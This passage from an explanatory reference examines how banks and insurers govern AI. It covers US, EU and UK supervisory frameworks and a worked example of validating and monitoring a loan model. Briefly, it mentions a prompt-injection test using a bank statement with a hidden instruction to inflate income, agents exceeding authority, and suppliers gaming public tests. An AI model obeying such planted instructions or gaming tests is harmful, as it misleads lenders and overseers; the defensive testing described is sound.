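The OCC's framework has 16 topics in six groups: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Its central idea is that controls should depend on what a system can do and how much harm an error would cause, rather than on how sophisticated it is. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* gives the OCC's example of a simple agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

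The OCC describes four tiers of risk. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), Tier 1 is for highly autonomous systems that could affect customers or money, and Tier 4 is for systems that people control and that expose no customer or financial data. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) puts autonomous payment agents and instant credit decisions in Tier 1. The OCC doesn't attach fixed controls to each tier or give a formula for assigning systems to tiers.

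Examiners may consider, among other factors, whether an AI agent's mistake can be reversed. An agent that wrongly blocks a suspicious $5,000 payment annoys the customer, but the bank can release the money the next day. If the agent instead releases the payment to a fraudster, the money may be gone within minutes. A bank could therefore let an agent block payments on its own but require a person to release them.

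The framework's controls include minimal permissions, caps on how often an agent can act and a tested way to switch it off, which would have limited some of the agent failures in the previous section. The OCC also expects human review to involve more than a person clicking "approve". According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if a new prompt or a vendor's update can change its behaviour.

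Vendors get particular attention. A bank may buy a customer-service tool from one company without knowing that it runs on another company's language model. If the second company replaces that model, the tool's behaviour can change even though neither the bank nor its direct supplier changed anything. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* suggests contract terms requiring vendors to disclose such changes and report incidents. These terms seem worth having because the bank may otherwise not know to repeat its tests.

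The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. But a bank that knows its examiner's likely questions will probably prepare answers, so the framework could have more influence than its legal status suggests. It applies only to banks the OCC supervises. States supervise about 79% of American banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), and the state regulators' umbrella group published its own questions and risk tiers for examiners in September.

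### What American states ask of insurers

Individual states regulate most insurance in the United States. Their regulators work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts model texts that each state can adopt or ignore.

The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. It states that existing laws, such as those against unfair discrimination, apply to decisions that AI makes or supports. It also calls for each insurer to have a written programme for governing its AI systems, including those from vendors. Regulators in states that have adopted the bulletin can ask to see this programme, although the bulletin creates no new offence.

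An insurer might not follow its written programme, so the NAIC has been developing the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a set of questions to help examiners find out what insurers actually do. The NAIC reports that twelve states have tested it since March 2026. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* says that some states used it in planned examinations and others as a separate questionnaire, and that states could add or change questions. According to Hilton in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, trade groups heavily criticised the project before the trial began.

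The questions come in four parts, which examiners can use as they choose. In Exhibit A, the insurer gives an overview of the AI it uses. Exhibit B covers governance, Exhibit C high-risk models, and Exhibit D the data those models use. Examiners are meant to seek documents that support the insurer's answers, though the NAIC leaves the standard for sufficient evidence to existing handbooks.

Version 7.0 of the NAIC's AI Risk Evaluation Supplement reflects more than 20 letters from trade associations, vendors and consultants. The Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes changes in both directions.

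| Removed or narrowed | Added |
| --- | --- |
| Question on testing for proxies | Question on whether validation is independent of development |
| Separate question on agents | Guidance on human review, especially for agents |
| Data questions for models that aren't high-risk | Questions on which changes trigger approval or new tests |
| Simple predictive models, if the regulator agrees | Prior authorisation as an example of direct impact on consumers |

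Removing the proxy question is the most worrying change, because an insurer that never tests for proxies is unlikely to notice one. States can still ask the question, but it won't come up if an examiner follows the standard text. On the other hand, the mention of prior authorisation adds the kind of decision that the inspector general studied at Medicare Advantage insurers.

Version 7.0's treatment of simple models is harder to judge. Many insurers set prices with generalised linear models, which give each characteristic, such as age or district, its own weight. Version 7.0 lets a regulator leave these models out, on the grounds that insurers already explain them when they file their prices with the state. It was possible to tell from Allstate's Maryland filing who would pay more, but only by analysing it, and even a transparent formula can charge loyal customers more. The NAIC refused an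 industry request to count only unlawful effects as "adverse consumer impact", so examiners can still ask about lawful price increases.

The working group planned to put version 7.0 to a vote at the NAIC's autumn meeting. Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026) confirms that the meeting took place in Dallas from 14 to 17 November, but covers investment rules. The Legal 500 article, dated the day after the meeting ended, still described adoption as a plan. Version 7.0 is therefore best treated as a draft, and adoption would not make it law.

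### The EU's binding duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the most specific of the main frameworks. Its list of high-risk uses of AI includes two in finance. One is assessing people's creditworthiness, unless the purpose is to detect fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that supply high-risk AI systems must manage each system's risks throughout its life, use suitable data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. A bank or insurer that uses one must monitor it, keep its logs, tell people when it is used on them and assign competent staff to oversee it. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires banks and insurers to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first using such a system, and gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly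 affect them. Breaches of the main high-risk duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties start on 2 December 2027. A later law postponed them from 2 August 2026, the date many websites still give. Under the 2024 text, they also don't apply to a system already in use on the start date until its design changes significantly. A lender that leaves an old credit model unchanged could avoid the duties for some time, even though an old model is more likely to have drifted.

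The Act addresses several of the failures described in this reference. Its data requirements cover biased and unrepresentative records, and its oversight rules mention the tendency of staff to rely too much on a system's output. But its high-risk list omits motor and home insurance, trading, ordinary payments and loans to companies. The list includes pricing in private health insurance but not decisions on claims, which were the subject of the nH Predict dispute. The Act's definition of AI also excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so it probably excludes a scorecard like Earnest's, whose weights were chosen by people.

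In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates the EU's insurance supervisors, tried to fill part of this gap. Its opinion explains how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the Act neither bans nor treats as high-risk. EIOPA asks insurers to assess each system's likely effects and choose proportionate controls for fairness, data, records, explanations, human oversight and security. The opinion is addressed to national supervisors and creates no new duties, but the insurance laws it interprets are binding. A motor insurer, for example, must already treat customers fairly, but has no detailed list of what that requires.

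### Britain's choice of existing rules

British regulators have decided not to write rules specifically for AI in finance. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they believe existing rules apply to AI and can deal with its risks.

- Under the Consumer Duty, firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and avoid causing them foreseeable harm.
- The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives accountable for parts of the business. The regulator can penalise one who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach.
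- Other rules require firms to keep important services running and to manage the risks of outsourcing.

The Bank of England's supervisory arm also sets expectations for banks' models, in a statement called SS1/23. Unlike SR 26-2, it counts a method as a model even if its output isn't a number, so a language model that sorts complaints into "refund" and "no refund" could qualify. It also suggests that banks consider similar controls for important rule-based systems. But it applies only to banks allowed to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, which leaves out many smaller lenders.

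In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury for taking a wait-and-see approach to AI. It warned of serious harm to consumers and the financial system. It wanted stress tests that model an AI-related shock, and it wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance on consumer protection and senior managers' responsibilities by the end of the year.

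The regulators kept their position on new rules but accepted that firms needed more clarity. The FCA had already defended its approach before the committee as technology-neutral and focused on outcomes, according to BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services*. In June, the trade publication FOW (2026) reported that the FCA was collecting examples from firms for a publication on good and poor practice. Buzzacott's *AI in asset management* reports that in the same month the FCA confirmed it did not intend to introduce AI-specific rules.

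The FCA published the examples on 19 October, before the committee's deadline. It praised firms that set a clear risk appetite and criticised some that had deployed AI tools before their governance was clear. The examples are not rules, but they may matter if something goes wrong, because a firm that repeated a published mistake would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The criticism also gives some support to the committee's position, since those firms deployed the tools even though binding governance rules already applied to them.

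A gap may remain around companies that the FCA doesn't regulate. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* describes an FCA review of AI in retail finance that left the Consumer Duty and the regime for senior managers unchanged. The FCA will also look again at the regulatory perimeter, the boundary between activities that need its permission and those that don't. If a technology company's general-purpose chatbot moves someone's savings to an unsuitable account, the Consumer Duty may apply only to the bank and not to the company that caused the mistake.

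### Which failures each framework covers

| Framework | Main coverage | What it asks for | Binding? | Failures it fits best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SR 26-2 (US, 2026) | Statistical models and non-generative AI, mainly at banks above $30 billion | Clear purpose, validation, monitoring | No | Drift, wrong targets, misuse of a sound model |
| OCC framework (US, 2026) | Generative AI and agents at national banks and other OCC-supervised institutions | No new duties, but examiners may ask about permissions, oversight and recovery | No | Agents that exceed their authority, prompt injection, vendors' changes |
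| NAIC bulletin and draft supplement (US) | Insurers, where states use them | Written AI programme, evidence for examiners | Only through existing state law | Unfair decisions, empty human review |
| AI Act (EU) | Credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing | Risk management, good data, records, oversight | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Biased data, over-reliance by staff |
| EIOPA opinion (EU, 2025) | Other AI in insurance | Controls in proportion to the likely effects | Only through existing insurance law | Unfair or unexplained decisions in areas such as motor insurance |
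| Existing rules (UK) | Financial firms, whatever technology they use | Good customer outcomes, accountable managers | Mostly | Foreseeable harm to customers |

SR 26-2 describes Upstart's type of problem well. It advises banks to compare predictions with outcomes and to recalibrate any model, including a vendor's, that strays from expectations. Upstart's engineers did something similar without any publicly known prompting. But many lenders on Upstart's platform are small banks or credit unions, which the guidance largely doesn't cover. The guidance also gives a bank little reason to worry about a model that is too cautious, because wrongly refusing applicants seldom threatens the bank's finances.

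None of these frameworks offers much protection against trading algorithms that learn to collude. Each firm's system could pass validation, stay within its permissions and have an attentive manager while investors elsewhere paid more than they should. The frameworks are similarly weak against herding, because the risk comes from what many firms do at once and each supervisor examines firms one at a time.

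International coordination could help. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the major economies, has consulted on sound practices for firms' use of AI. Its recommendations don't bind anyone until its members write them into their own rules. The board may be more useful for comparing information about shared suppliers than for adding another list of principles, since one vendor can serve banks in twenty countries.

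### The case for flexible principles

Supporters of principles-based regulation usually start by pointing to how fast AI changes. An opinion article in American Banker argues that the American agencies left generative AI and agents out of SR 26-2 because no fixed framework could keep up with them, not because governance is unnecessary. The EU's experience partly supports this argument. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add provisions for general-purpose models during the negotiations. They then postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, shortly before the original start date.

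The technology's rapid change is a weaker reason for regulators to give no guidance at all. The OCC published its framework for examiners less than seven months after the agencies said the technology was too new for their guidance, and it plans to revise the framework as the technology changes. Harker (2026) also argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some usable tools.

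Principles also let firms match their effort to the risk. A rule requiring annual validation of every model would apply equally to one that approves mortgages and one that predicts how many cashiers a branch needs. A bank with 400 models that each take three weeks to validate would need 1,200 weeks of work a year, or about 26 full-time validators, most of them checking models that could do little harm.

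Meeting a precise threshold can also be falsely reassuring. If a lender's only legal duty were to keep its adverse impact ratio above 0.8, GPT-4 Turbo's decisions in the mortgage experiment described earlier would have met it. Under a general duty to treat applicants fairly, the lender would at least have had to explain why race changed the model's answers.

Too much caution also does harm. The same American Banker article says that SR 11-7 was about the risk of using bad models, while SR 26-2 also recognises the risk of not using models. A good credit model can approve people whom a cruder one would refuse, so a rule that makes models expensive to introduce may keep some of those people from getting a loan.

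### The case for specific rules

Critics of principles reply that firms can't tell when they have done enough. Another article in American Banker criticises SR 26-2 for leaving banks to settle many questions about agents themselves. It cites a finding that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021. But the uncertainty is real, and even some who favour flexibility want more detail. TheCityUK, which represents the British financial industry, wants the FCA to work with firms to find the uses of AI where guidance would help most, while keeping the current regime flexible.

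Firms may also be more likely to respond to principles by writing documents than by taking action. In the British survey from the first section, AI policies were far more common than ongoing monitoring. Some of the firms without monitoring may use AI only for minor tasks that need little monitoring. Even so, a rule requiring monthly calibration checks on any model that refuses loans would be easy to understand, and an examiner could immediately tell whether a firm had followed it.

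Some financial rules already work this way, such as the EU's automatic stop on repeated algorithmic trades and Britain's ban on charging renewing home and motor insurance customers more than new ones. Both apply whether or not the firm uses AI. The insurance rule is particularly good at dealing with a failure that model testing misses, because it limits the price the customer pays and doesn't require anyone to prove what the model was optimising for.

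Other specific rules are much harder to check. In February 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they could use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient would need post-acute care, but could not end care based on that prediction alone. This addresses the main allegation about nH Predict almost exactly. But an insurer can reply, as UnitedHealth does, that a doctor made every decision, and a regulator then has to find out how often the doctors departed from the forecast.

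Specific rules are best suited to failures that regulators already understand and can measure from outside, such as runaway orders and higher prices for loyal customers. A detailed rule against learned collusion would be premature, because nobody yet knows how to recognise it in a real market. A general duty is more useful in that case, since the regulator doesn't have to predict exactly how a system will fail.

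General duties depend on supervisors who can object early. In the United States, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has asked the agencies to withdraw recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that she warned the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to stay ahead of AI-related risks. Her letter focuses on cyber threats, but the same problem arises with a badly calibrated credit model. If examiners have to wait until a bank's practices are demonstrably unsafe, they may act too late to help customers the bank has already refused.

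## How are failures looked for before a system is used?

A bank that finds a fault in a loan model before launch loses some of its analysts' time, but one that finds it a year later may already have refused thousands of people who would have repaid. Banks therefore write down what a model is for, have people who didn't build it look for faults, and introduce it gradually. These steps work fairly well for ordinary credit models but are less reliable for rare failures and for language models that a supplier can change.

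Suppose a bank makes loans of £1,000 to £5,000 through its app. It receives 100,000 applications a year and wants to replace its old scorecard with a machine-learning model that predicts the chance that a borrower will fall 90 days behind within a year. The bank will refuse anyone above 10%. As in the first section, it earns £100 on a good loan and loses £900 on a bad one. One of the model's inputs is monthly income, which a language model from an outside supplier extracts from the applicant's bank statement.

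### Purpose, ranking and possible failures

The developers first enter the model in the bank's inventory of models. They record who owns it, what data it uses, its target and its cut-off, as well as what the bank will use it for (small personal loans of one to three years) and what it won't (car loans and overdrafts). Before testing the model, they write down the results they expect, such as approving half of applicants and seeing 5% of borrowers default, because if they set the pass mark after the tests, they would be tempted to accept whatever they got.

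The bank then ranks the model by the harm it could do to decide how much testing it needs. As the previous section showed, ranking it by the value of its loans alone could miss harm to the people it refuses. According to the FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025), many respondents wanted firms to rank systems by how critical their decisions are and how much autonomy they have. These criteria would put this model near the top, because it will make 100,000 decisions a year with nobody checking them. It would rank lower if it only sorted applications for loan officers to read.

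Next, the developers, loan officers and fraud staff list the ways the model could fail and choose a test for each.

| Possible failure | Test | Finding that would delay the launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The target misses late defaults | Follow old loans to the end of their term | Loans with equal scores have very different losses |
| The code misreads a field | Change one input at a time | A recent missed payment lowers the predicted risk |
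| The economy changes | Use later loans and a simulated recession | Defaults far exceed predictions |
| The model overstates one group's risk | Compare predicted and actual defaults by group | A gap too large to be chance |
| A fraudster alters a bank statement | Submit doctored statements | The altered income gets through |
| Staff use the model for car loans | Try to score a car loan | Nothing blocks the request |

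### How validators test the model

Validators first check the target, the outcome a model is trained to predict, because a model can predict the wrong outcome very accurately. Here they follow old loans to the end and find that 5% of borrowers fell 90 days behind in the first year, whatever the length of the loan, but 11% of three-year loans had defaulted by the end. The model values three-year loans at an average of £50 each (100 − 1,000 × 0.05), but the bank loses an average of £10 on each (100 − 1,000 × 0.11).

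They also check how the bank collected its data. Many British lenders granted payment holidays in 2020, so some borrowers who couldn't pay don't appear as late in the records. A subtler problem arises if the bank updates a customer's address after its debt collectors trace them. Past defaulters will then seem to have moved recently, and the model will learn to rate people who have just moved as riskier. It will do very well on old records, but this pattern won't help it assess new applicants, whose addresses haven't been updated in this way.

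The developers fitted the model to loans from 2021 to 2023 and tested it on other loans from the same years. Validators repeat the test on 10,000 loans from early 2025, because the model will be used on loans made after the period it was fitted to. It predicts 500 defaults, but 590 occur. Chance would usually account for a difference of only about 22, so the model is underestimating risk by about 15%. Applicants with a predicted default risk of 8.5% really have a risk of about 10%. The developers can correct this by multiplying every prediction by 1.18, but the validators then need a different set of loans to check the correction. The test is also somewhat out of date, since the bank had to wait a year to see who defaulted.

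Changing inputs one at a time can expose mistakes in how data is coded. Suppose a model predicts a 13% risk for someone who missed a payment one month ago, and the prediction falls gradually to 7% if the missed payment was five years ago. When a validator enters zero months, the prediction drops to 6%, because the database stores a zero for people who have never missed a payment. The model can't distinguish them from someone who missed one this week. This method doesn't test combinations, so validators also change several inputs at once. They have to keep the invented applicants realistic, because a score for a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job is of little use.

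To simulate a recession, validators can cut applicants' incomes, increase their debts and raise the assumed default rate. Suppose true risks rise by half, but the model's predictions rise by only a fifth because most applicants still have a job when they apply. The bank's 10% cut-off would then let in people whose true risk is 12.5%, and the bank would lose £25 on each. Validators should also check whether the model overreacts, as Upstart's did, by feeding it several months of purely random variation in repayments and seeing how far its approvals move. Both tests depend on assumptions about what a recession or normal variation looks like, and the next recession may be different.

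Comparing predicted with actual defaults for each group can show whom the model wrongly refuses. Suppose the bank once approved 2,000 recent immigrants with short British credit records. The new model predicts that 7% of them, or 140, would default, but only 100 did. If the model overstates risk by the same proportion for immigrants above the cut-off, the bank will refuse those who score between the cut-off and 14%, even though it would make money on them. The adverse impact ratio would show that the model approves fewer immigrants, but not that it misjudges their risk.

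Finally, validators try to make the system fail. They leave fields blank, enter a negative income and submit the same application 20 times with small changes to find out what gets it approved. They also upload a statement with a hidden instruction for the system to report a higher income. A significant number of respondents told the FCA that rigorous stress tests like these deserved more emphasis. Many also warned that every AI model has weaknesses that appear only in use.

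### Who can stop a release?

Finding that three-year loans lose money does little good if the bank launches the model anyway. Effective challenge, or critical review of the model, requires reviewers with standing in the bank as well as expertise and independence, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

A validator may have the expertise to find the late defaults but lack the authority to act on them. If the head of lending sets her bonus, she has a reason to call the problem minor. She has real authority if the bank's technology staff can't install a model without her approval and only the board's risk committee can overrule her, in writing. The written decision makes a named person answerable if the loans go bad.

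Pressure to approve a system can also affect its test results. *A Methodology for Assessing the Risk of Metric Failure in LLMs* (Flanagan, Das and colleagues, 2025) warns that experts who mark a language model's answers may score them too generously, knowingly or not, to speed up its approval. The researchers, most of whom work at the American bank BNY, rate this as a medium-probability, high-impact risk, based on the judgement of experts at the bank rather than measured frequencies. Their remedies include rotating reviewers and hiding information that could bias them.

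The American agencies say that good validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its staff. This is sensible for a small bank with three analysts, who may have to check each other's work, but it gives less support to a validator whose manager wants a quick launch. The agencies also accept that a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete, if it considers controls such as limits on the model's use or closer monitoring. If a bank does this habitually, its validators will be reviewing decisions it has already made.

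The National Law Review reports that the FCA found firms with no formal process to test, challenge and approve uses of AI. Another firm had set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before deployment, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Such a panel would be more useful if it could refuse proposals as well as comment on them.

Giving validators a veto can also do harm, by delaying a model that is better than the one in use. Some respondents told the FCA that internal committees can focus too much on worst cases, and one firm said people expected AI to be almost perfect even where it did better than a human could. If a new model would wrongly refuse 2,000 fewer people a year than the old scorecard, a six-month delay would mean 1,000 more people wrongly refused a loan. The validator should therefore compare the new model's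 mistakes with the old scorecard's, as well as checking them against the pass mark.

### Running beside the old process

The bank now corrects the zero-months mistake and runs the model on live applications for six weeks, while the old scorecard still makes every decision. This is often called a shadow run. Of 12,000 applicants, the scorecard approves 6,000 and the new model would approve 6,300, but their decisions differ for 1,500 people.

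| | New model would approve | New model would refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scorecard approves | 5,400 | 600 |
| Scorecard refuses | 900 | 5,100 |

The 600 get their loans, so the bank can later check whether the new model was right to reject them. About 78 will default if their average risk is 13%, as the model predicts, and about 48 will if it is really 8%. The bank can't learn whether the 900 would have repaid, because the scorecard rejects them and they get no loans. A shadow run can therefore show whether a new model is too strict, but not whether it is too generous, unless the bank also lends to a sample of the 900.

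A six-week shadow run is too short to show defaults, but long enough to expose practical problems. For example, the income reader may fail on joint accounts, which were missing from the development data. A shadow run also doesn't show how customers would react to the new model's offers, because customers never see those offers.

The next step is a small release with limits. The bank sends 5% of applications, about 100 a week, to the new model. It caps each loan at £2,000 and returns all applications to the scorecard if the approval rate moves outside a set range. If the model normally approves half of applicants, weekly approvals will fall outside 45 to 55 by chance in about one week in four. With so few applications, a range wide enough to avoid frequent false alarms can catch only large failures. A range of 35 to 65 would give a false alarm less than once in ten years, but it would probably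 miss a fall as large as Upstart's, which here would mean 43 approvals instead of 50.

The fallback also has to work, so staff should rehearse switching back to the scorecard while they still remember how to run it. One of the FCA's examples was a firm that built its product around a single AI model and had to redesign it when the supplier retired that model.

Someone then has to decide whether to release the model fully. Respondents asked the FCA whether 90% accuracy would be enough or whether a model should reach 95%. Neither figure is very informative for loans, because if 5% of borrowers default, a program that predicts that everyone will repay is 95% accurate but identifies none of the defaulters. The bank would learn more by comparing the model with the scorecard on profits, wrongful refusals and results for different groups. In this example, the bank could reasonably release the model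 for one-year loans but send it back for three-year loans, because its target misses the late defaults.

### What 3,000 successful trials can show

Counting failures works best when a single case can show that the system failed, as when software that reads income from bank statements misreads one. A single loan default, however, doesn't prove that a credit model failed.

Suppose staff check the reader on 3,000 statements and find no mistakes. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. With a failure rate of 0.1%, that is

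0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So a reader that fails once in 1,000 statements would still have about a 5% chance of passing the whole test. At 95% confidence, the bank can rule out failure rates above about 0.1%, but not lower ones. There could still be up to about 1,000 failures in a million decisions, or 100 a year at this bank, though the true number may be much smaller.

A quick way to find the limit is to divide 3 by the number of trials.

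| Independent trials with no failures | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures in a million decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If one of the 3,000 trials fails, the limit rises to about 0.16%. If the supplier then changes the reader to fix the fault, the earlier successes came from a different version, so strictly speaking the count should start again.

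The trials also have to be independent. If the bank makes 3,000 statements by rewording 30 originals 100 times each, and all versions of an original tend to pass or fail together, it effectively has closer to 30 trials. The highest failure rate consistent with the results is then nearly 10%.

Testing likely problems directly is much more efficient. Suppose one statement in 1,000 is in a foreign currency. A random set of 3,000 will contain about three of these, and if the reader gets half of them wrong, the test still has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding no error. If the bank instead tests 300 foreign-currency statements and finds no failures, it can put an upper limit of 1% on their failure rate. Because these statements are so rare, that is at most about ten such failures in a million decisions. But the bank can do this only for problems it has thought of, so a good list of possible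 failures may be more useful than thousands of extra random trials.

Flanagan and colleagues say that experts often have time to check only a handful of outputs, so they miss rare but critical failures. They suggest having a second language model check most answers while experts examine some in depth. However, if the second model notices only 80% of mistakes, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.125% after 3,000 trials with no reported failure. It could be higher still if both models tend to misread the same statements, because the second model will then miss the mistakes that matter most.

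### What changes with language models and agents

The scorecard always gives the same application the same score, but a language model may give different answers to the same input. Suppose the income reader usually finds £2,400 a month on a particular statement, but one time in ten it misplaces the decimal point and returns £24,000. A single test will probably miss this, while 20 runs have about an 88% chance of catching it. The bank can also have the reader process every statement twice and have a person check any that give different results. This would catch most random errors, but not a mistake that the reader makes every time.

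The range of possible inputs is also much larger than for the credit model, which receives a fixed set of fields, so validators can check the highest and lowest value of each. A bank statement can be in another language or contain a joke in a payment reference. Customer messages are harder still, because people in difficulty may not say so directly. Lewis Silkin reports that the FCA warned firms against relying too heavily on language models to spot vulnerable customers without proper testing and safeguards.

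An agent also takes actions, so validators need to check what it does along the way. Suppose the bank has an agent collect missing documents from loan applicants. It might complete every application correctly but email one customer's payslip to another. Validators can run it with invented customers and an email system that doesn't send anything, then read its log. They can't test every possible route, because an agent with five options at each of ten steps has nearly ten million. A few respondents also told the FCA that firms usually test AI models individually, although they increasingly connect several of them. At this bank, the income reader and the credit model could each pass their own tests but fail together if the reader outputs monthly income and the credit model is built for annual income.

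A supplier's update can also make test results obsolete. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) points out that the update may not set off any alert, because no single part of the system is broken. At this bank, a new version of the income reader might start counting transfers from savings as salary.

*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) argues that one-time validation is inadequate for generative and agentic systems, a concern the OCC shares. This is true of systems that continue to learn in use, but many language models stay fixed between updates, even if their answers vary. If the bank's contract lets it keep a particular version, its test results will remain useful for as long as its customers' statements stay similar. It can save its 3,000 test statements and run them again before accepting a new version, keeping some secret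 from the developers so that nobody adjusts the system just to pass. This won't help if the supplier changes the model without telling the bank.

### The FCA's AI Live Testing

The FCA offers some firms help with this work through a scheme called AI Live Testing, which it proposed in April 2025. The scheme is voluntary, and the FCA chooses participants from applicants that already have a working prototype, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service*. Staff from the FCA and its technical partner Advai, a London company that tests AI systems, help participants develop, assess and deploy their systems. The regulatory news page *Live Updates* lists three phases: discovery, a check of the firm's testing framework, and tests of the system itself.

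The first group had seven firms, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The FCA (2026) reports that a second group of eight, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, began testing in April 2026. Their projects include payments by agents, explanations of credit scores for consumers and detection of money laundering.

There are few published results so far. The FCA plans to release its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, after testing ends. In October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice, including 20 short case studies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The examples draw only partly on the scheme, and also on supervision and other work, so they don't measure what live testing found. In one example, a firm that had used AI to reword its replies to complaints tried the new wording on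 a sample of consumers before using it, and they found it clearer. Other firms had assumed, without checking, that their AI's output was clear.

The evaluation would be most useful if it reported how many faults firms found only under live conditions, and how many systems they changed or abandoned as a result. Even then, the findings might not apply to other firms, because the participants volunteered and the FCA selected them. A response published on the Royal Statistical Society's website supports the proposed scheme but warns that firms may treat taking part as approval, despite the FCA's disclaimers. That could make a firm less careful, even though a few months of testing can't rule out rare failures any better than the 3,000 trials above.

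### Can a bank test a model it can't see inside?

Suppliers often keep their code and training data secret. If the bank's income reader fails on some joint accounts, the bank can't inspect the training data to find out why, or to predict which other statements it will fail on. Some respondents told the FCA that suppliers may also be unable or unwilling to disclose known biases or margins of error, and that firms tend to use only in-house models as a result.

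However, most of the tests in this section need only inputs and outputs, so the bank can run its own statements through the reader, compare the results for different groups and upload doctored documents without seeing any code. Access to the code would be of limited help, because even the developers of a large language model can't reliably work out from its code how it will read a particular statement. A bank without the staff for these tests can hire an outside party to run them, and the American agencies accept this.

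Some tests require information that only the supplier has. Suppose a bank buys a credit score from a company that collects repayment records from many lenders, including this bank. If the company used the bank's early 2025 loans to build the score, testing it on those loans would make it look better than it is. The bank needs to know when the company's data ends so that it can test the score on later loans, and it may have to wait a year for the results.

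A contract can require the supplier to disclose that date, give notice of updates, and keep the old version available while the bank tests the new one. A large bank may be able to insist on such terms, but a small lender probably can't. Some respondents suggested standard tests that many firms could use when dealing with suppliers. This would spread the cost, but if the test questions became public, suppliers could train their models to pass them.

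A bank that can't get the information can still rely less on the supplier. It could write a short program that adds up the salary payments on each statement, and have an employee check any total that differs from the AI reader's figure by more than 10%. The program wouldn't work on every statement, and checking the differences would take staff time. But this check would catch many large mistakes, including those introduced by a secret update, before they affected a loan decision.

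## How are failures noticed once a system is in use?

A system that passed every test can start making mistakes after launch because its customers, its data or a supplier's software has changed. The earliest signs of this appear within a day, but they don't show whether the change has harmed anyone. Clearer evidence takes months, and for some mistakes it never comes.

Suppose the bank from the previous section has launched its loan model, and the supplier of its AI income reader then updates the software without telling the bank. The new version might overstate incomes by counting transfers from savings as salary, or understate them by leaving out overtime.

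### Which signals arrive first

| Signal | When it appears | If the reader overstates income | If the reader understates income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed inputs | Next day | Average income rises | Average income falls |
| Changed outputs | Within a week | More approvals | Fewer approvals |
| Overrides | Within weeks | Staff reverse some approvals | Staff reverse some refusals |
| Complaints and appeals | Weeks to months | Almost none | Some, from people who know they earn enough |
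| Defaults and losses | Four months or more | More defaults than predicted | Nothing alarming |

The bank gets nearly 300 applications a day. If incomes average £2,400 a month with a standard deviation of £1,000, chance will typically move the daily average by about £60, so a jump of £200 would stand out the next morning. A rise in approvals from 50% to 55% is harder to see in one day's figures but would be obvious after a week.

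Overrides depend on someone checking the application. If the bank sends applications close to the cut-off to a loan officer, the officer may open a statement and notice that the system misread the salary. Complaints take longer, and nobody complains about getting a loan they shouldn't have. For refusals, reading the complaints is more useful than counting them. If the bank usually gets ten a week, it will get 16 or more by chance about one week in twenty. But if eight of the 16 mention income and normally only one does, the software that reads the statements has probably gone wrong.

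Defaults are the last warning sign to appear. The first payment is due a month after the loan, and a borrower isn't in default until they are 90 days behind, so the bank sees no defaults on a new loan for four months. By then it will have made about 17,000 more loans. Defaults also can't reveal wrongful refusals, because applicants who were refused have no loan to default on.

The Legal 500 notes that controls on data before deployment were more common in the British survey than ongoing monitoring. According to The Paypers, the FCA also found firms that did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. This bank could easily make that mistake. If applicants used to type in their own income, its old monitoring reports would not check what the reader extracts.

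How often a firm needs to check an AI system depends partly on how quickly the system can change. A presentation at the August 2026 meeting of American insurance regulators listed the speed of change through drift or vendor updates as one of five factors for judging an AI system's risk, according to Mondaq, a site that republishes articles by law firms. A scorecard on a bank's own servers might need only a monthly check, but a language model that a supplier can replace overnight needs a daily one.

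### The population stability index

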